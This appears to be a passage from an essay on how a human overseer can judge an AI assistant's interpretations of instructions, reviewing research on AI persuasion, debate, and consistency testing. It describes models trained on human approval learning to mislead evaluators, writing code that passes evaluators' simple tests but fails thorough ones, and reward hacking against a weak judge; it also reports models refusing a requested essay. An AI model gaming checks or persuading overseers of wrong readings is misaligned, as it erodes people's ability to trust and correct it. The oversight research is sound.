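*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the two rates that matter here. Psychology students answered thirty questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and let it make things up. In the first discussion, before the model had any track record, it persuaded 84 percent of the students who disagreed with it when it was right and 57 percent when it was wrong. If those rates replaced the ones in the table, the overseer's approval would raise the chance of a right reading from 80 percent to about 85.

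Even this modest gain seems to have depended on what the students already knew. The first discussions were about questions they felt very sure of. On the questions they were least sure of, the model was no more persuasive when it was right. In one experiment it persuaded 76 percent of students of true answers and 82 percent of false ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The model's success at persuading students was therefore the best evidence that it was right when they needed the least help. An overseer who has no idea what an unclear instruction means is more like the unsure students.

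A good record can make a wrong argument more dangerous. In a third experiment, the model tried to talk students out of a correct answer that they were, on average, 95 percent sure of. When it had been right in four earlier discussions and the students had seen the correct answers, it persuaded 67 percent of them. A one-line message from a source with the same record, giving the wrong answer without an argument, persuaded only 25 percent. The students had good reason to trust a source that had been right four times, but the conversation clearly made the wrong answer more persuasive.

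If the model had been wrong four times, it persuaded 21 percent. But its record made no significant difference when the students never saw the correct answers. An overseer who never learns how her past approvals turned out may also be unable to use an assistant's record.

### Debate champions and political opinions

AI systems can now out-argue expert debaters, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Each persuader discussed British policy questions with members of the public by text. The researchers measured how far people's agreement moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and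 competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The advantage seems to come mostly from volume. The AI systems wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only matched the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then. Across the experiments, the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

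Making a model more persuasive can also make it less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 19 models on almost 77,000 British adults, with checks of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. The most effective of eight strategies was to tell the model to rely on facts and evidence. With that instruction, only 62 percent of one GPT-4o version's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other strategies. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told another model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but persuaded no more people. More likely, a model that has to supply many facts gets more of them wrong, and listeners don't notice.

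These results apply only indirectly to an overseer's work. Most policy questions have no agreed right answer, so the experiments can't show how much more often right conclusions persuade than wrong ones. A listener also can't check the 37 claims the AI makes, on average, in a fourteen-minute chat about housing or immigration. An overseer such as an office manager, by contrast, can open a contract and look for a signature, and if she gave the instruction herself, she knows what she wanted.

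The results on charity are even further from the question of interpretation, because deciding to be generous is very different from deciding what someone meant by "draft". In the 2026 experiments, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, a conversation with an AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser by about 7 pence.

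The finding about false claims applies best to overseers. An overseer who reads a long note about files she hasn't opened is in much the same position as those listeners. The effects on opinion mostly faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that would help her little because she approves a deletion on the day she reads the note.

### Training on human approval

The AI systems in all these experiments had instructions to persuade, which AI office assistants normally don't have. But a model can learn to persuade without them. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people approve of, or that a second model predicts they would approve of. If people approve of some wrong answers, the training rewards those too.

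Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but evaluators approved more of their mistakes. For the passages, approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent with one source of feedback and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent with another. For programs, it rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent.

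In the programming experiment, evaluators mostly ran a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. It learned to write tangled programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed more thorough ones. An assistant could learn something similar if its developer trains it on the approvals of an overseer who always checks the same two or three things.

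The models were small and the evaluators were hurried, so we can infer little about current assistants from the exact rates. The effect of the reward is probably the more lasting lesson. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for answers that were actually correct, the models' mistakes misled people far less often.

### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed that the judge, a person or a weaker model, hear two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers instead of hearing only one system. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If so, an opponent should weaken the case for a wrong reading more than the case for a right one.

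*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) gave this idea some early support. Models with information that the judge lacked argued for opposing answers over several rounds, and the researchers also ran the debates with the sides swapped. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate helped weaker judges in this setting, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Skill at arguing can therefore help the judge when both sides have it. Without hidden information, debate has not consistently done better than letting the judge answer alone. An assistant that has read every file in a folder is closer to the case with hidden information.

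Carro and colleagues then tested whether debate could correct people's mistaken beliefs. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Other participants questioned a single AI advocate, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Their accuracy hardly changed, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

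*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone who must decide whether to accept one model's answer hears from only one advocate. Debate should help such a person, but 57.6 percent accuracy is not far above a coin toss. The reported percentages also imply only 92 participants in the debate group and 80 in the other, so the difference between their final scores could be due to chance.

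Using a cheaper AI model as the judge would save the overseer's time, but the results are inconsistent. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

Rhetoric can also sway a human judge even when an opponent argues the other side. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a device such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Overall, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit.

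This probably overstates the danger from an ordinary debate. The researchers kept only devices that had already swayed at least one AI judge. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy or explain the jargon, and an opponent is useful largely because of such replies.

Debate may be more useful in training, where it could reduce the problem that Wen and colleagues found. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve competition mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with the critic, at 74.7 percent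 compared with 72.6, but accuracy then held up as training continued. This matters because on most tasks developers have no answer key they can use to decide when to stop training.

In early trials the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which also kept it from explaining some points properly. Length helped the AI systems in the political conversations too, so an overseer might sensibly limit the length of an assistant's note. But the limit would also make correct readings less persuasive, so it would improve her judgment only if it weakened wrong readings more.

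Debate may not keep working as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but all four succeeded less often as the system grew stronger.

### Checkable steps and verifiable facts

An overseer can also ask for an argument in short steps and check each one. Suppose every argument has five steps, and the argument for a wrong reading has exactly one faulty step. She spots a faulty step 70 percent of the time and wrongly rejects a sound step 1 percent of the time. Right readings will then pass all five checks about 95 percent of the time, and wrong ones about 29 percent. These rates are almost the same as in the top row of the table, even though she misses 30 percent of faulty steps.

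The method is related to iterated amplification, a 2018 proposal for training AI systems. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* explains that iterated amplification combines answers to easier questions into a training signal for a harder one.

With the supplier contracts, she could check separately whether the 2022 agreement has a signature, whether the 2025 agreement replaced it, and whether people in her office call signed contracts drafts. The first two checks take a minute each, and the answers don't depend on how well anyone argues. The third needs judgment, but at least she knows which step needs it. Some arguments are harder to divide, because each step may look sound on its own while the word "draft" changes meaning between the second step and the third.

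She could go further and ignore the assistant's reasoning, counting only the facts she can verify. This protects her against invented evidence, which Wen and colleagues often found in the arguments for wrong answers, but not against true facts chosen selectively. Suppose a different note recommends deleting the 2022 agreement because its filename contains the word "draft", nobody has opened it for a year and a newer agreement has replaced it. All three statements could be true, but the argument still fails because it leaves out the signature, and she won't discover that by checking what the note includes.

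This kind of omission is a known weakness of single advocates. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a 2023 experiment in which human judges made many of their errors because the advocate had obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent with access to the folder would have a strong reason to mention the signature. If there is no opponent, the overseer can at least ask the assistant for the strongest fact against its own reading, or open the file.

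### Time and opposition in court

Courts hear opposing arguments and have time to check them. The judges in *Skidmore* could compare the Administrator's brief with what the employees and Swift had argued, reread it, and look for cases it left out. By contrast, the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues talked to the model for just over a minute on average, and Wen's evaluators had ten minutes at most. Some of the models' success may be due to haste that a court would avoid.

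Hearing both sides doesn't prevent every mistake, as Judge Wilson's misreading of the Administrator's bulletin shows, but the employees in that case could at least appeal.

An overseer can borrow some of these safeguards. Before a step that nobody can undo, she can wait a day, or ask a colleague who hasn't read the note to look at the folder. She can also read a written explanation instead of discussing the step with the assistant. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word written message. But for dozens of routine instructions a day, these precautions would be a greater burden than most of the mistakes.

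### The cost of refusing to be persuaded

Someone who stops listening to an AI's arguments because she knows it can out-argue her would throw away many correct readings. In the illustration, refusing all 100 readings avoids 20 mistakes but loses 80 right answers, so it makes sense only if a mistake does more than four times as much harm as losing a right answer. That may be true of destroying signed contracts, especially if refusing just means asking the user what she meant, but it is hardly ever true of sorting memos.

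Persuasion also corrects people. The students GPT-4.5 persuaded of true answers in their first discussion had been confidently wrong. If the participants who read the debates about science and technology had refused to change their minds, their accuracy would have stayed at 41.3 percent.

An overseer's scrutiny can be worthwhile even if it filters readings poorly. If wrong readings persuade her 90 percent of the time, she stops two out of 20 but also rejects four right readings. Leaving aside her time, that is worthwhile if accepting a wrong reading does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one. If wrong readings persuade her only 30 percent of the time, she stops 14 of the 20 while rejecting the same four right ones.

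She can estimate how often she accepts wrong readings. A colleague could have the assistant argue for fifty readings that the colleague knows to be wrong, and mix these notes, unmarked, with the ordinary ones. If she accepts only fifteen, her approval should count for a good deal, but if she accepts forty-five, she should rely on facts she can check, an opponent or a fixed rule. The test is imperfect, because a mistake the assistant makes on request may be easier or harder to spot than one it makes on its own. Her colleague should also tell her afterwards which notes were wrong, since the students learned to discount a bad adviser only when they saw the correct answers.

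## Consistency of an AI's readings across paraphrases and repeated runs

An overseer can measure an AI assistant's consistency without knowing the correct readings. She gives it the same instruction many times, or in different words, and counts how often its reading changes. To measure how often wrong readings persuade her, she would need a colleague who already knows the right ones. Consistency was one of the factors that gave an agency's view weight in *Skidmore*, and it is much easier to test in an AI system because the system can interpret an instruction repeatedly without remembering its earlier readings, while the Administrator would have remembered his bulletin.

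### Resample agreement, paraphrase consistency and semantic entropy

Resample agreement is how often repeated runs on identical wording give the same reading. Language models normally choose each next word partly at random, so one instruction can lead to different readings. Suppose there are two possible readings and a share p of the runs gives the first. Two runs picked at random both give the first reading with probability p², and both give the second with probability (1 − p)², so:

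resample agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The consistency score is 1 if every run gives the same reading and 0.5 if the runs split evenly between two readings. With two readings, 0.5 is the lowest possible score, so 0.58 is poor. A small sample can also miss a rare reading. If a model gives the second reading in 5 percent of runs, an overseer who tries 20 runs has about a 36 percent chance of never seeing it.

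Paraphrase consistency is how often a system keeps the same reading when someone rewords the instruction without changing its meaning. The overseer can measure it by comparing the majority reading for each wording, or by pairing single runs from two wordings and calculating how often they agree. She can compare the rate from paired runs directly with resample agreement.

If the assistant replies in free text, someone first has to decide which replies express the same reading. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a method for this. They sample several answers to a question, usually ten, and use a language model to group the ones that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question is about the capital of France. Semantic entropy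 measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. In the simplest version, P(c) is the share of answers in group c:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

It is zero if all the answers fall into one group, and it rises as they spread more evenly over more groups.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on general knowledge, biology and arithmetic problems with six models of the time. Given a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the incorrect one has the higher semantic entropy about 79 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. The figure was 69 percent for a version based on exact words instead of meanings.

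The result depends heavily on how the method groups answers. In one example, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups, which made the model's correct answer look uncertain. The opposite mistake could be worse for an office assistant. For example, a grouping model might treat "move to the recycle bin" and "delete permanently" as the same plan.

### Five wordings of one instruction

Suppose the overseer of the supplier contracts writes five paraphrases of the manager's instruction and runs each one 20 times on a fresh copy of the folder. On reading A, drafts are unsigned versions, so the assistant keeps the signed 2022 agreement. On reading B, a draft is anything older than the current contract, so the assistant deletes the 2022 agreement.

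| Wording | Runs giving reading A | Resample agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "Delete the old drafts" | 20 of 20 | 1.000 |
| "Please remove the old drafts" | 19 of 20 | 0.905 |
| "Get rid of the old drafts in this folder" | 18 of 20 | 0.820 |
| "The old drafts can be deleted" | 20 of 20 | 1.000 |
| "Delete the drafts that are out of date" | 6 of 20 | 0.580 |

Overall, 83 percent of the runs give reading A, but most runs of the fifth wording do not. Mean resample agreement is about 0.86, while two runs from different wordings agree only about 68 percent of the time, so the assistant's reading depends on the wording as well as on chance.

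Six A readings out of 20 is far too few to be chance if the fifth wording works like the others. We can be slightly less sure that the model favors B under that wording, because an evenly split model would give reading A six times or fewer in about 6 percent of such tests.

The overseer shouldn't treat the 83 percent as the probability that A is right, since it depends on which wordings she happened to try. If three of them had produced results like the fifth and two like the first, A would have had only 58 percent. If she had tested only the manager's own words, she would have seen 20 matching answers and no sign that the reading depended on the wording.

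The overseer should start by rereading the fifth wording. "Out of date" may suggest that a newer agreement has replaced the old one, in which case the wording is not a true paraphrase and the assistant was right to treat it differently. But if the manager might have used those words to mean the same thing as the others, the test has revealed a real uncertainty. The overseer should then ask whether signed contracts should be removed once newer ones replace them, and let the assistant remove only the unsigned versions until she has an answer.

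A hundred runs are excessive for a single folder, since the manager could answer that question in a minute. They make more sense for a standing instruction that the assistant will apply to hundreds of folders.

### Legal questions and insurance disputes

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured how often models change their answers when given identical text. They took 500 federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented and had an OpenAI model summarise each in five paragraphs, with the names changed and the best arguments for each side. They then asked three leading models of 2024 who should win, 20 times for each case. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, to zero. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers were not all the same.

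| Model | Questions with unstable answers | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A legal expert reviewed pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the arguments or interests differently between runs. An overseer who read only one answer from such a pair might well have accepted it.

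Claude 3.5 was much more stable than GPT-4o, but it did not agree with the courts any more often. The courts' decisions are a rough standard, since the judges disagreed among themselves in these cases. Each pair of models agreed 70 to 79 percent of the time, much more often than any model agreed with the courts. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have favoured one side, or that similar training leads models to similar answers. If either explanation is right, the models' agreement is weak evidence about who should have won.

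Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, varied the wording instead. They asked 15 models about 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a GPS system damaged in a car accident counts as a car "accessory". Each question took nine forms, including whether the policyholder was covered, whether he was not covered, and whether the model disagreed that he was covered. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same answer in all nine forms. Five of those nine combinations came from GPT-4, which gave the same answer in eight of the nine forms for another 63 disputes.

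These figures understate how consistent models would be in an office, because some of the forms contain double negatives that also confuse people, and most of the 15 models were small or had little training beyond predicting text. But even without the four most troublesome forms, the answers were unanimous only 33 percent of the time.

Purushothama and colleagues wrote their variants by hand to keep the question's content as constant as possible. They note that in an earlier study, Jonathan Choi had a model write 2,000 versions of each of five disputes, and some versions changed the wording more substantially. An overseer who lets an AI system write her paraphrases can test far more of them, but she will be less sure that a changed reading is a mistake.

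Newer models are more consistent. Purushothama and colleagues report that Petersen and colleagues (2026) found GPT-5 relatively robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering, although its answers still did not match people's judgments well. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, conclude that the best models are less sensitive to framing than smaller ones but sometimes give implausible answers. This isn't independent confirmation, because Schneider also worked on the insurance study. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 as its leading model, and current systems may be even more consistent.

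That progress makes a consistency test less useful as a warning, because the test can't detect a wrong answer that stays the same when the question is reworded.

### Rules written for AI systems

Developers also train models on written rules, often using other models to judge whether a reply complies. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested how far such judges agree. They adapted 56 rules from an early version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude and asked five models whether replies in real chatbot conversations followed them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The models disagreed in over 85 percent of conversations on a rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", perhaps because an ordinary reply, such as a recipe,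 doesn't indicate any desire.

He and colleagues found two ways to reduce the disagreement. Telling the models which method of interpretation to use, based on courts' methods, generally made the five models agree more often. They also had a model reword some of the rules, then had a single judging model apply each version under twelve methods of interpretation. When a rule to "minimize overall threats to humanity" became "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", the average entropy of the judgments fell from 0.413 to 0.033.

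They warn that a more consistent rule may not be the one its author intended. Another of their revisions changed a duty to "respect" everyone's privacy into a duty not to "infringe upon" it, and the entropy fell from 0.345 to 0.096. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the new rule arguably requires less, because a reply can avoid infringing upon anyone's privacy without protecting it.

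Disagreement can also show that the rules conflict. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values. In one, a user asks for a board-meeting paragraph that promises a 50 percent saving from cloud computing and leaves out every caveat. Twelve models gave substantially different replies to more than 70,000 of these requests.

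The researchers then had three models, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge replies from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. A majority of the judges found fault with all five replies on 9.7 percent of the requests where the five models disagreed most, and on 0.7 percent of those where they disagreed least.

The judges also disagreed often, although all three were given the same document. Any two of them reached the same verdict 68 to 77 percent of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.42, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the reply because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged it inaccurate because it left out established theories. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and concluded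 that most came from different interpretations of the document rather than oversights.

### When consistent readings are wrong

If two runs give incompatible readings of the same instruction, either at least one reading is wrong or the instruction is unclear enough to support both. Either possibility is a good reason to look more closely. The disagreement doesn't show which reading is wrong, though, and the wrong reading may be the more common one.

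Consistency is weaker evidence, because a model can repeat a mistake as reliably as a right answer. One of the insurance policies covered damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". A sculptor filled her bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint ruined her walls. Only 17 percent of people thought the policy covered her. GPT-4 gave "covered" a probability at least 85 percentage points higher than "not covered", so nearly all repeated runs would have given the unpopular answer.

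Several models can share a bias too. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues considered this a breach of the Model Spec, under which models should present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Whether it was a breach is debatable, since factual accuracy is also among the document's values, but the models' agreement doesn't settle the question.

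Agreement among models can also hide a reasonable alternative reading. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers from a Thai bar exam. Where the grading rules gave no guidance, the examiners split two to one between two coherent readings, but 22 of the models matched or came close to the majority's.

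*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects to a federal judge's use of ChatGPT to find the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" because the question assumes that there is one correct answer. If the word is unclear, a model that always gives the same definition makes it look clearer than it is.

Sampling settings can also make a model's readings consistent. A model that assigns a probability of 51% to one reading and 49% to another may give the first almost every time at a temperature of zero. The overseer should therefore test the assistant at its normal settings and run each test without access to its earlier answers.

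Training is another possible cause, since a model that a developer rewards for repeating its readings may learn a stock answer. Three of the models in the insurance study gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when the researchers asked a plain yes-or-no question, and Purushothama and colleagues compare such models to stopped clocks. A model that always answers "yes" looks perfectly consistent however often the same question is repeated, but rewording the question to ask whether the policyholder is *not* covered exposes the fault.

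Changing a fact, such as whether the 2022 agreement is signed, catches some errors that rewording misses, because a stock answer will stay the same when it should change.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong, a limit it shares with simpler measures. This is because the calculation includes no outside facts. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes semantic entropy as depending only on the model's own distribution of outputs.

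To find mistakes that an AI makes consistently, the overseer needs some instructions whose meaning she already knows. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) applies this idea to contracts, where the right answer is the term the parties would write, and finds that interpreters can recover that term from the surrounding context. The overseer could build a similar test from old instructions that users later explained.

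### An agency's years and a model's runs

When an agency keeps a reading for twenty years, successive officials have had chances to reconsider it, and the companies it hurts have had reasons to attack it. A reading that survives this is likely to reflect settled judgment, unless nobody ever examined it seriously. Twenty runs of one model are more like one official answering the same question twenty times, because they may take only a minute and nobody raises an objection between them.

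Suppose two readings, A and B, start out equally likely and a model picks the right one 80 percent of the time. If its runs were independent, each run that chose A would multiply the odds in favor of A by four, and five such runs would make them 1,024 to 1. But if the model's training fixes its reading of each instruction, the other four runs add nothing and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Real models fall between these two cases, and the more often a model repeats its mistakes from run to run, the closer it is to the second.

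An agency's consistency also lets people plan. An employer can arrange night shifts around a bulletin that has stood for years. People can similarly plan around an AI assistant's practice over several months, but not around test runs they never see. If the assistant has always kept signed contracts, a manager may say "delete the old drafts" because she expects it to keep them again. The overseer then has a reason to preserve that practice even if another reading of the instruction is slightly better. Evidence of the practice comes from the activity log, not from resampling.

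Such reliance is fragile, because a developer can replace the model overnight and the new one may read the same instruction differently. He and colleagues point out that training models on written rules largely lacks safeguards like precedent, which holds courts to their earlier rulings. An overseer can rerun her five wordings after each update. She can also add the manager's answer to the assistant's standing instructions, so the next model doesn't have to work out whether a signed contract is a draft.
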